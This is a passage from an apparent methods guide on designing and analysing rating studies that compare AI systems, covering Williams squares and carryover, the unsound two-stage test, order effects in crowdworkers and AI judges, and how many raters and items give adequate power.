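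| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2→3, 3→1, 1→4 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3→4, 4→2, 2→1 |
| Rater 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4→1, 1→3, 3→2 |

Four systems can form 12 ordered pairs, and the last column contains each of them once. The zigzag works because its steps all differ in length. On a circle numbered 1 to 4, the step from 1 to 2 is one place forward, from 2 to 4 is two, and from 4 to 3 is three. Adding 1 to every number leaves these lengths unchanged, so across the four rows, a step of each length starts once from every system. In the shifted square, every step is one place forward.

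With an odd number of systems, the zigzag repeats some steps and misses others. For five systems it runs 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, with steps of one, three, three and one. Reading the rows backward supplies the missing steps of two and four, so the planner uses the square together with its mirror image, and each ordered pair occurs twice. Williams's rule is that n systems need n orders if n is even and 2n if n is odd. For three systems, the six orders are all the possible orders.

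Raw averages are still biased in a Williams square, because no system ever follows itself. In the example, the averages of systems 2, 3 and 4 each drop by 0.1 points because each system follows system 1 once. System 1's average does not drop, so its lead over each of them is 0.1 points too large. Comparisons among the other three are now fair. With n systems, the remaining bias in a comparison of two systems is the difference between their carryovers, divided by n. The orders A-B and B-A form a Williams square for two systems, so half the difference remains.

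One way to remove the rest is to begin each row with an extra, unscored output from that row's first system. Every system then follows every system, including itself, once, and the carryovers cancel under the model.

The other way is to estimate the carryover. In the notation of the lme4 software, the analyst adds a variable for the system the rater has just seen, with its own value for the first output:

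```
lmer(rating ~ system + previous + position + (1 | rater)
     + (1 | rater:system) + (1 | item) + (1 | item:system))
```

A Williams square allows a correction for carryover with little loss of precision. If the model also allows for every rater and position, the correction raises the variance of a difference between systems by 10% in the Williams square for four systems, but makes it 5.5 times as large in the shifted square. For three systems in six orders, the increase is 25%. For two systems in two orders, the correction requires comparing one group of raters with the other.

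In simulations reported in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, a model with a carryover term gave unbiased estimates when carryover existed, but had less power than a model without the term when there was no carryover.

### One step, whatever comes next

The Williams square is based on a model in which carryover from an output affects only the next rating. If a rater still has the output before last in mind, the square may not balance its effect. *Experimental Designs Balanced for Pairs of Residual Effect* (1950) gives designs in which every system follows each ordered pair of the others equally often, but these need n(n − 1) orders for n systems, which is 12 for four systems and 90 for ten.

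The model also assumes that the carryover from a system is the same whichever system is rated next. Medical statisticians have criticized this assumption as unrealistic, and it is doubtful for ratings too. An excellent summary may make a mediocre one look poor without lowering the rating of another excellent one. Carryover also depends on the particular output a rater has just read, and a good system sometimes produces a bad output. The term for the previous system captures only the average influence of that system's outputs.

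These squares are practical with human raters. In *edibble*, Tanaka (2023) describes a study in which 29 people scored ten compositions by beginners in Japanese. The researchers used three 10 by 10 Williams squares, which provide 30 orders, and left one order unused. In the full set, each composition would immediately follow every other composition three times. Without the unused order, nine of these ordered pairs occurred only twice.

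The raters were 10 native teachers of Japanese, 8 non-native teachers and 11 native speakers who did not teach. When Tanaka generates a layout of this kind in software, the native teachers fill one complete square, but the non-native teachers share theirs with two non-teachers. The comparison of the compositions is then nearly balanced across all raters, but not within the non-native group. If researchers plan to report groups separately, each group needs its own complete squares.

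### Why testing first is unsound

It seems sensible to test for carryover and use both scores only if the test finds none. Grizzle proposed this *two-stage procedure* for two-period drug trials in 1965, and it became standard advice. In a rating study, the analyst would add up each rater's two scores. Every rater scores A once and B once, so the average totals of the two order groups should differ only because of unequal carryover or chance. If they differ significantly, usually at the 10% level, the analyst compares A with B using only the first scores.

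Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that the two-stage procedure produces too many false positives. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, illustrates the problem with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, with no treatment difference and no carryover. A 5% test should find a false treatment difference in about 50 trials. The ordinary within-patient test did so in 50 and the first-period test in 53, but the two-stage procedure did so in 91. The carryover test wrongly detected carryover in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first-period test then found a false treatment difference.

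The reason is that both tests respond to the same chance differences between the groups. Suppose several lenient raters happen to be in the group that starts with A. Their high totals make the test indicate carryover. The analyst then drops the within-rater comparison, which would have canceled the leniency, and compares only first scores. A looks better because the lenient group scored A first and the other group scored B first. In Senn's simulation, the correlation between the carryover statistic and the first-period statistic was 0.92.

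The carryover test also misses most real carryover. Suppose ten raters score one output from A and then one from B, and another ten score B first, with the variance components from the three-rater example (2 for raters, 0.25 for rater-by-system interaction and 0.5 for the residual). The standard error is 0.27 points for the gap between A and B but 1.38 for the difference between the carryovers, because the test compares raters' total scores, and differences in rater severity don't cancel from those totals. A carryover difference of 0.6, enough to bias the gap by 0.3, would produce a significant result in about 13% of studies, compared with 10% if there were no carryover.

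Liu and Zhang prove, under mild conditions, that the carryover test always has less power than a test of the treatments on first-period data. When they subtracted 0.20 points from the second survey answers of everyone who had one of the orders, the carryover test was still not significant. Confidence intervals computed after such a test usually contain the true value less often than their stated level. If there is no carryover difference, this shortfall occurs exactly when using both periods is more precise, and that added precision is the reason for running a crossover study.

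More than 30 years after Freeman's paper, Senn (2022), in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, still found researchers using it. It is better to choose the analysis in advance and report how much carryover would change the conclusion, so that readers can judge whether that much is plausible. In the survey experiment, the estimated difference was −0.278 on a three-point scale, and the upper end of its 95% interval was about −0.21. Only half the carryover difference enters the estimate, so the carryover difference would have to exceed about 0.43 points before the interval reached zero.

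### Washout and the radiology crossover

In medicine, the main protection against carryover is a *washout period*, a pause long enough for the effect of the first treatment to disappear. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, Senn calls adequate washout the only defense. A rater of AI outputs can take a break, or score a filler output from outside the study between any two study outputs. The filler has its own carryover, but if it is always of the same kind, it affects every system equally. Scoring fillers also nearly doubles the rater's work.

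Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had high-school students judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis in two sessions 28 days apart. The students worked unaided in one session and with advice from a deliberately imperfect AI classifier in the other. The researchers randomized 68 students, 34 to each order. The long gap reduced carryover, but it also gave students time to drop out. Seven who had started without AI and ten who had started with it, a quarter of all the students, missed the second session.

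Accuracy against the X-rays' original labels was 60.4% without AI and 65.3% with it. A panel of radiologists later judged 23 of the images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy against the panel's verdicts was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis.

Baltay and colleagues tested for carryover and report that they detected none (p = 0.554). They did not use the test to choose between analyses, so they avoided the two-stage procedure. But the result is weak evidence that carryover was absent, because the test compares two different groups of about 25 students each. After 28 days, students should remember individual X-rays less well, but they may still have a skill they learned from the AI. Half of them had used the AI before working alone, and its heatmaps had shown them where to look. If this raised their later unaided accuracy by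 four points more than ordinary practice would have, the study would understate the benefit of AI by two points.

According to the panel's verdicts, the odds of a correct answer were also 24% lower in the second session than in the first. This lowered the AI results more than the unaided results, because 27 students used the AI in the second session and only 24 worked unaided. Adjusting for the session raised the estimated odds ratio for AI from 1.16 to 1.19.

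The most useful safeguard was that students in the AI session recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, then gave a final one. Comparing the two answers shows the effect of the advice without comparing sessions. Under the original labels, the advice turned 184 wrong answers into right ones and 59 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points. Under the panel's verdicts on the 27 clear images, the counts were 61 and 40, a net gain of 1.5 points.

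### Sequence effects among crowdworkers

A month's break between sessions does not prevent one output from influencing the rating of the next within a session. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for that influence in existing datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. They predicted each label from the worker's previous label while controlling for the right answer, which was an expert's label or, for translations, the average of many workers' labels.

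In two yes-or-no tasks, workers tended to alternate between answers. One task asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the other asked which of two events happened first. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, giving one answer reduced the odds of giving it again by about 16% in the sentence task and 43% in the event task. Either contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain this.

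Translation scores showed assimilation instead. Workers rated how well Spanish-to-English translations preserved the meaning, on a 100-point slider. Among reliable workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations. This influence shrank from 0.044 in the first third of each batch of 100 to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because workers were still settling on a scale at the start. Among workers who failed the quality checks, the influence was 0.19. Ratings of emotion in news headlines showed no clear effect once Mathur and colleagues excluded the poor annotators.

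A slope of 0.03 has little effect on a comparison between two systems. If carryover depends only on how good the previous output was, equally good systems have equal carryover, which can't create a false gap between them. In the A-B and B-A orders, assimilation of this size shrinks a real gap by 1.5%, and the rejected workers' slope shrinks it by about 10%, so neither can reverse the order of the two systems. A shifted Latin square with several systems is more vulnerable to bias, because one system may always follow the best competitor while a close rival always follows the worst.

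The effect on individual translations can be larger. Translations that followed a low-scored one averaged 0.18 standard deviations below those that followed a high-scored one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12, because everyone who had a given batch saw it in the same order. The slope of 0.03 predicts a difference of only about 0.07, so some of the 0.18 may reflect which translations happened to follow which. This is hard to separate from the influence of the previous score when the order is fixed. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every worker a different random order, so that sequence effects become independent noise. They did not expect the effects to change system rankings much in their data, where the order of the systems was already random.

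### AI judges that score a batch

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) studies the same problem in language models used as raters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected 30 research proposals. Each judge received all 30 in one prompt and gave its verdicts in sequence, so earlier verdicts could influence later ones. Li and Ding repeated this with 200 random orders of the proposals, which produced 6,000 verdicts per judge.

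Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Part of this gap would arise without any influence. Each batch contained every proposal once, so after an acceptance the proposals still to be judged are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, that alone could produce a gap of up to 3.4 points. But Li and Ding also fitted a model that allows for each proposal's quality and for how lenient the judge was in each batch:

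log-odds of acceptance = proposal's quality + effect of earlier verdicts + first-position effect + batch effect

All three judges were still less likely to accept a proposal after accepting the one before. For Gemini, accepting one proposal cut the odds of accepting the next by about 41%. The influence lasted one step for Gemini, but three steps in the best-fitting models for the other two judges, which is longer than a Williams square can balance. Li and Ding then collected 100 new batches and compared them with the fitted models' predictions. The models' 95% intervals contained 34 of the 36 observed frequencies of one verdict following another.

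Li and Ding tested Williams squares by simulating verdicts from the fitted models. Each contest had six items, one best and five equal to each other, and the item with the highest acceptance rate won. The table shows how often the best item won.

| Judge | Batches | Random orders | Williams orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 46.7% | 47.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 48.0% | 49.9% |
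| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 48.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 49.8% | 49.3% |

The gains for Claude were 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points before rounding, and Gemini had none. Each difference has a standard error of 0.71 points, so the smallest gain could be due to chance.

The judges differed mainly in how they treated the first item. In the simulated contests, Claude had a 91% chance of accepting an average item in first place, 42% in second and about 51% later on. Gemini's chances ranged only from 66% to 70%. Random orders sometimes put one item first more often than another. Any Latin square of orders prevents that, including the Williams square and the shifted one. Li and Ding did not simulate an ordinary Latin square, so their results do not show how much of the gain, if any, came from balancing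 neighbors. Williams orders improved the results little when the analysis estimated the position and carryover effects directly.

### A bias that balance leaves in place

Li and Ding also examined comparisons between two groups of items, such as the outputs of two systems. Suppose system B's two outputs each have log-odds of acceptance of −0.5, or a 38% chance. System A's two outputs have log-odds of −2.5 and 1.5, or chances of 8% and 82%. Both systems have the same average quality on the log-odds scale, −0.5, but A has the higher acceptance rate, at 45%. This difference does not depend on the order of presentation, so rearranging the outputs cannot remove it.

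With more verdicts, the error is more likely to appear statistically significant. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality but very different spreads. A test on the acceptance rates, designed to have a 5% false positive rate, gave false positives in 18.1% of studies with 30 batches and 54.9% of studies with 150. The rate for a standard test based on the fitted model was between 3.8% and 5.5%.

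Whether this counts as a bias depends on the question being asked. If an editor will publish whatever the judge accepts, A supplies more publishable outputs, and 45% against 38% is the right comparison. The acceptance rates are misleading only for comparing average quality on the underlying scale. That average depends on the assumed shape of the curve, as it does in the ordinal models for human ratings.

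Li and Ding's real-data example compared two statistical methods for finding related terms in research papers. An earlier human evaluation had favored one of them. Acceptance rates from GPT-5.4-mini favored the same method, those from Claude were inconclusive, and those from Gemini significantly favored the other. With the fitted model, the results from GPT-5.4-mini and Claude matched the human evaluation, and those from Gemini were inconclusive. The human evaluation is not a neutral standard, because it came from the paper that introduced the favored method, and Li was that paper's first author. Many of the judges' verdicts were also unanimous, and in such cases the estimated quality depends partly on the fitted model's assumptions.

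### From AI judges to human raters

The arithmetic of balance applies to any rater whose scores depend on position or on the previous output. The effect of unequal spreads also applies whenever people give yes-or-no verdicts or use a bounded scale. Li and Ding model carryover by letting the previous verdict, rather than the identity of the previous item, influence the next one. An analyst of human ratings can do the same by adding the rater's last score to the model, which allows for a good system's occasional bad output. This requires a record of the order in which each rater saw the outputs.

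The size and direction of the effects vary from study to study. The AI judges and the crowdworkers doing yes-or-no tasks avoided repeating an acceptance, but the translation raters' scores moved toward their previous ones. The professional translators who scored several translations on one screen showed a slight contrast effect. A pilot study on the actual task is therefore a better guide than any of these results.

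The remedies also differ for AI judges and human raters. An evaluator can give an AI judge each output in a new conversation, so that nothing carries over, but may still choose to have it judge outputs in batches, which saves computation and lets it compare items. A human rater always remembers something of the last output, and would memorize the same 30 proposals if asked to judge them in 200 different orders. A human study therefore has to balance its orders across raters and across new items.

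## How many raters, items and repeated ratings

A study can collect 300 ratings of each system from three people or thirty, and on ten prompts or 300. The standard error of the comparison can differ by a factor of two between these plans, even though the total number of ratings is the same.

Suppose the raters and the items are both samples of wider populations, and every rater scores systems A and B equally often in an order that balances drift and carryover. When one rater scores both systems on one item, severity and item difficulty cancel, which leaves

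A minus B = true gap + rater's preference for A + item's advantage for A + remainder

The remainder contains the three-way interaction and the error. Each of the last three terms is the difference between two independent effects, one for A and one for B, so its variance is twice the matching variance component.

If all raters score all items, the study averages this difference over every pairing of a rater with an item. A rater has the same preference on every item, so the average contains only as many independent preferences as there are raters. An item's advantage is the same for every rater, so it contains only as many independent advantages as there are items. The remainder is new each time. This gives the variance formula of Judd and colleagues:

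variance of the difference = 2 × (rater-by-system / raters + item-by-system / items + remainder / ratings per system)

If each rater has private items, every rating of a system involves a new item. The number of items then equals the number of ratings per system, and the formula becomes

variance of the difference = 2 × (rater-by-system / raters + (item-by-system + remainder) / ratings per system)

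The table applies these formulas to components of 0.05 for rater-by-system, 0.2 for item-by-system and 0.75 for the remainder. Every plan collects 300 ratings per system. The middle columns show how much each component adds to the variance of the difference.

| Plan | Rater-by-system | Item-by-system | Remainder | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters share 100 items | 0.0333 | 0.0040 | 0.0050 | 0.21 |
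| 3 raters, 100 private items each | 0.0333 | 0.0013 | 0.0050 | 0.20 |
| 30 raters share 10 items | 0.0033 | 0.0400 | 0.0050 | 0.22 |
| 30 raters in groups of 3, 10 items per group | 0.0033 | 0.0040 | 0.0050 | 0.11 |
| 30 raters, 10 private items each | 0.0033 | 0.0013 | 0.0050 | 0.10 |

Rater-by-system variance is the smallest of the three components, yet with three raters sharing 100 items it accounts for 79% of the variance of the difference. Giving each of those three raters their own items barely helps, because items were not the main source of error. Thirty raters who share only ten items do no better than three raters, because the result depends on which ten items the researchers chose.

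Having the same rater score an output twice is usually a poor use of ratings, because it reduces only the error and not the three-way interaction. Suppose 0.5 of the 0.75 is error. If the thirty raters each had five private items and scored every output twice, the standard error would be 0.11 instead of 0.10. A few repeats are enough to check a rater's consistency.

### False positives with few raters

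As in the emoji study, a paired test over item averages leaves out the rater-by-system term. When three raters share 100 items, the test's standard error is 0.09 instead of 0.21. If people in general had no preference between the systems, the test would still give a significant difference about 36% of the time.

Steen and Markert (2021) found a similar figure using variances estimated from real ratings. They fitted an ordinal model to the summary judgments from their 60-rater block design, letting differences between systems vary by annotator and by document. They then set the average differences between systems to zero and generated artificial ratings of 100 documents, with three judgments per summary. For each design, they ran 2,000 trials of two standard tests, the t-test and a randomization test, which shuffles the system labels to see what differences arise by chance.

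When three annotators judged everything, the tests found a false difference in about 40% of trials instead of the intended 5%. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each annotator judged a single document and the analysis averaged the judgments for each document.

Many published evaluations may have had this problem. Of the 95 that Steen and Markert surveyed, 34 used a t-test or analysis of variance, and 47 reported no statistical analysis. Twenty-five reported five or fewer annotators, nine reported more than ten, and 58 gave no total. The 40% rate applies to the smallest panels, so without those missing totals, we can't tell from the papers how many of the published differences it affects.

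Steen and Markert suggest two remedies. One is a mixed model with random effects for annotators' preferences. The other is to average the ratings within each block of annotators and documents, then test the block averages, of which their own design would provide 20 independent values per system. Block averaging only works if the researchers plan the blocks in advance, since crowdworkers who can rate as many outputs as they like won't form separate groups.

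### Power and its ceiling

A correct test avoids the false positives, but with a small panel it will often miss a real difference. Suppose A is truly 0.3 points better than B in the worked example. Three raters with 100 private items each would find a significant difference 15% of the time, and thirty raters with ten private items each would find one 84% of the time. The smaller panel does worse partly because its standard error is larger and partly because the test needs a stricter cutoff when the variation in preferences is estimated from only three raters.

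Adding items to the three-rater study would hardly raise its power to detect that 0.3-point gap. The table shows the power if each rater could score an unlimited number of items.

| Raters | Highest possible power |
|---|---|
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 30 | over 99% |

Judd and colleagues describe this ceiling for a fixed set of stimuli and a growing number of participants. In one of their examples, each stimulus belongs to a single condition, and differences among stimuli account for 30% of the variance. By their formula, the power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation levels off at about 19% with eight stimuli and 70% with 32, however many people take part. They call the result surprising because many researchers assume that enough participants will always provide adequate power.

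In evaluations of AI, prompts are usually easier to find than raters, so the number of raters tends to limit precision, as it did in the emoji study by Sadab and Sakhawat. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the same limit for benchmarks scored by AI judges. Only adding judges reduces the error from judges' preferences for particular systems, and the paper calls adding items for that purpose futile.

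In Steen and Markert's simulations of human ratings, which kept 100 documents and three judgments per summary but varied the total number of annotators from three to 75, power dropped sharply when there were few annotators. Steen and Markert also compared private with shared documents at the same number of judgments, with five documents per annotator. Private documents always gave more power, especially in small studies, because the study then covers more documents. For example, three annotators cover 15 documents if each has a private set but only five if they share. The simulations used the observed differences between systems, which probably makes the power figures too high, so Steen and Markert advise using the figures only to compare designs.

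When two systems are almost equal, adding raters may still leave a study too small to tell them apart. If 52% of independent votes favor system A, a study needs about 4,900 votes to detect the difference with 80% power. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analyzed large sets of human preferences and found that most comparisons had similarly small margins and required far more judgments than researchers typically collect. An inconclusive result therefore often means that the study was too small, not that the systems are equal. Lee also shows that when all types of prompt are about equally informative, no way of distributing the votes among them helps much.

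Curated benchmarks in Lee's data had less variation between prompts and made differences between systems easier to detect. But Judd and colleagues point out that choosing similar participants or similar stimuli raises power and narrows the conclusion. Prompts chosen because they separate the systems clearly may also exaggerate the gap that users would notice.

### One rating per item or several

For a fixed number of ratings, the formulas favor rating each output once. Riley and colleagues likewise found that rating each translation once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many translations twice. In practice, evaluators have mostly collected several ratings per output. In Steen and Markert's survey, 62 of the 95 evaluations collected several judgments per summary and only five collected one.

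Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google have nevertheless argued for more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues concluded in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) that even five to ten are too few for many common measures. In its 2026 bootstrap study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, the group urges dataset creators to consider having more people respond to each item.

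Much of the conflict comes from a difference in what people rate. In Steen and Markert's study they score the systems' outputs, while in the bootstrap study they label items, for instance as safe or unsafe conversations, and a model does well if its labels resemble theirs. The bootstrap researchers resampled real labels to create an ideal model A, then replaced some of A's labels at random to create a slightly worse model B. They then looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to tell the two models apart.

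The human ratings in that task supply the reference answer for each item, and some measures depend on how opinion divides. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic. Model A correctly predicts 60%, and model B predicts 80%. With only one rating per comment, the observed share is either 100% or 0%. A's average error is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 points, and B's is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44 points, so the worse model appears better. Collecting single ratings of a million similar comments would only make this wrong result more certain. With many ratings per comment, A's error approaches zero and B's approaches 20 points.

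A study that compares average scores doesn't need an accurate score for any single output, because unusually high ratings of some outputs offset unusually low ratings of others.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) tested how the best way to divide a fixed budget of ratings between more items and more ratings per item depends on the measure. They simulated studies with 100 to 50,000 total ratings and one to 500 ratings per item, using models fitted to five sets of labels. Their measures included accuracy, the share of items on which a model matches the most common human label, and total variation, which compares the whole distribution of labels. The table shows the smallest budgets they tried that gave a significant difference between the models, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at each.

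| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text across cultures | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more items when the goal is to match the majority vote, and more raters per item when the goal is to capture the range of opinion. The pattern has exceptions, such as job-related tweets in 12 categories, where accuracy did best at 100 ratings per item. The advice also depends on how one defines reliability. For total variation, p-values were usually lowest with many ratings per item, but confidence intervals were narrowest with ten or fewer.

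The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* draw each item's ratings independently and ignore who gave them, as do those of Homan and colleagues. The bootstrap study improves on this by keeping track of raters, but it ties the number of ratings per item to the number of raters. Because all 123 raters in DICES labeled all 350 conversations, simulating 40 ratings per item means using 40 raters for the whole study, and simulating one rating per item means that one person labeled everything. The advantage of many ratings per item may therefore be partly an advantage of many raters, which the planning formulas also show.

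The data on toxic comments separate the two better, because different people labeled each batch of 20 comments, so adding comments also adds raters. In simulations that preserved these batches, accuracy and three related measures needed the fewest ratings in total when each comment had one, while measures of the whole distribution did best with ten to 40 per comment. This fits the explanation, but the DICES results do not fit it completely. In the DICES simulations, accuracy did best with 40 ratings per conversation even when new raters were drawn for each conversation, whereas *Forest vs Tree* found that one was best for the same dataset. The best number evidently depends on how the simulation generates ratings as well as on the measure.

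An evaluation of AI outputs can also need many ratings of each output. If a company wants to estimate what share of people would find a particular reply offensive, and the true share is half, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five ratings and 5 points with 100. If the company only wants to know which system gives fewer offensive replies on average, it learns more by having those 100 people rate different replies.

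### What private items give up

With private items, no two people rate the same output, so researchers can't measure whether raters would agree. They also can't identify the outputs raters would disagree on, which is a problem for anyone who plans to study the failures or reuse the ratings as training data.

They can still measure whether raters prefer different systems, as in the three-rater example, where nobody shared an item.

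Raters can agree poorly on single outputs and still produce a stable comparison of systems, so agreement on outputs is a poor guide to the reliability of system averages. Steen and Markert measured agreement on the coherence of summaries and found a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yet when they split the judgments into halves that shared neither annotators nor documents, the system averages from the two halves had a correlation of 0.96. The systems differed widely, which makes such a high correlation easier to reach.

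A small amount of overlap between raters can recover most of what is lost when each rater scores private items, but the arrangement of the overlap matters. Suppose thirty raters each score ten items, and two of those items are the same for everyone. The two shared items supply a fifth of all the ratings, so a plain average gives them far too much weight, and the standard error rises from 0.098 to 0.132. Leaving them out of the comparison gives 0.106, and weighting them optimally gives 0.105. The shared items provide thirty ratings of each of only four outputs, so they give little information about agreement on other items.

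A better arrangement puts the raters in a ring. Each rater has eight items that no one else rates, plus one shared with the rater before them and one shared with the rater after them. The study then covers 270 items, 30 of which have two raters. The standard error of the plain average is 0.100, almost the same as with no overlap. Sixty outputs have two ratings each, which the analyst can use to measure agreement. The shared items also link all the raters, so the analyst can estimate each rater's severity separately from item difficulty.

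Private items may also be impractical. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 participants each respond to 15 stimuli. The study needs 15 stimuli if all participants share them, 450 if each participant has a private set, and 45 if three groups of ten each have their own set. An AI evaluation can often collect hundreds of prompts cheaply, but if each item is a medical case that a specialist has to write, sharing items within groups is the sensible compromise. In the worked example, groups of three raters gave a standard error of 0.11 with a third as many items as the fully private plan.

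### The cost of another rater

If only the number of ratings mattered, the best plan would give each rater a single private item. Steen and Markert reject this as unrealistic because every annotator has to be recruited and instructed. When these fixed costs matter, the number of private items per rater that gives the most precision for the money is

items per rater = √( (fixed cost per rater / cost per item) × (item-by-system + remainder) / rater-by-system )

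Here the cost per item covers rating both systems' outputs. In the worked example, the ratio of variances is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If preparing a rater costs as much as rating ten items, the best number of items per rater is √(10 × 19), or about 14. The table compares three ways to spend a budget equal to the cost of rating 600 items.

| Raters | Items per rater | Items in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
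| 3 | 190 | 570 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 14 | 350 | 0.10 |
| 54 | 1 | 54 | 0.19 |

For the same money, 25 raters produce fewer ratings than three raters, but the comparison is twice as precise. If preparing a rater cost as much as rating 100 items, as it might for specialists who need long training, the best number would rise to about 44 items per rater. The fixed cost should include practice outputs, because without practice, raters who score only a few items would spend much of the study in the period when they are learning fastest.

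### Planning with a pilot and a simulation

All these formulas need variance components, which usually come from a pilot study or an earlier evaluation. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies the same factors as the real study. If the main study will use private items, the pilot can too, because the formula needs only the rater-by-system variance and the sum of the other two components. Choosing between private and shared items requires a separate estimate of the item-by-system variance, so several raters need to rate at least some of the pilot's outputs.

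The standard error is a safer target than a reliability coefficient, which also depends on how much the systems differ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that an estimate of system variance has only as many degrees of freedom as there are systems, minus one, while error components are estimated from tens of thousands. But the system-by-judge component stays uncertain when there are few systems and judges, no matter how many items they cover.

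Judd and colleagues offer an online calculator that computes power from variance components. It codes the two conditions as +1 and −1, so the rater-by-system and item-by-system components in the worked example would be entered as 0.025 and 0.1.

Simulation is more flexible and can include ordered rating scales, unequal workloads or raters who quit. A guide titled *power analyses*, for software in the programming language R, divides the work into four steps:

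1. Create the design, with one row for each planned rating.
2. Generate artificial ratings from assumed system differences and variance components.
3. Analyze them with the model planned for the real study.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the analysis detects the difference.

The last step can count outcomes other than significant results. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) defined success as recovering the ranking of the systems and aimed for a 90% chance of success. In 300 simulated studies per setting, the ranking was recovered 87% of the time with a sample size of 60 and 92% of the time with 80. The researchers treated 80 as the minimum for their human evaluation and aimed for about 100. The margin was sensible because the 95% interval for the 92% figure was 89% to 95%, which includes values below the target.

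More simulations would narrow that interval but would not correct a wrong assumption about the raters. If the pilot in the worked example suggested a rater-by-system variance of 0.05 and the true value was 0.15, a design with thirty raters and ten private items each would have 62% power, not 84%, to detect the 0.3-point gap. The simulation therefore needs to cover a range of values for this variance.
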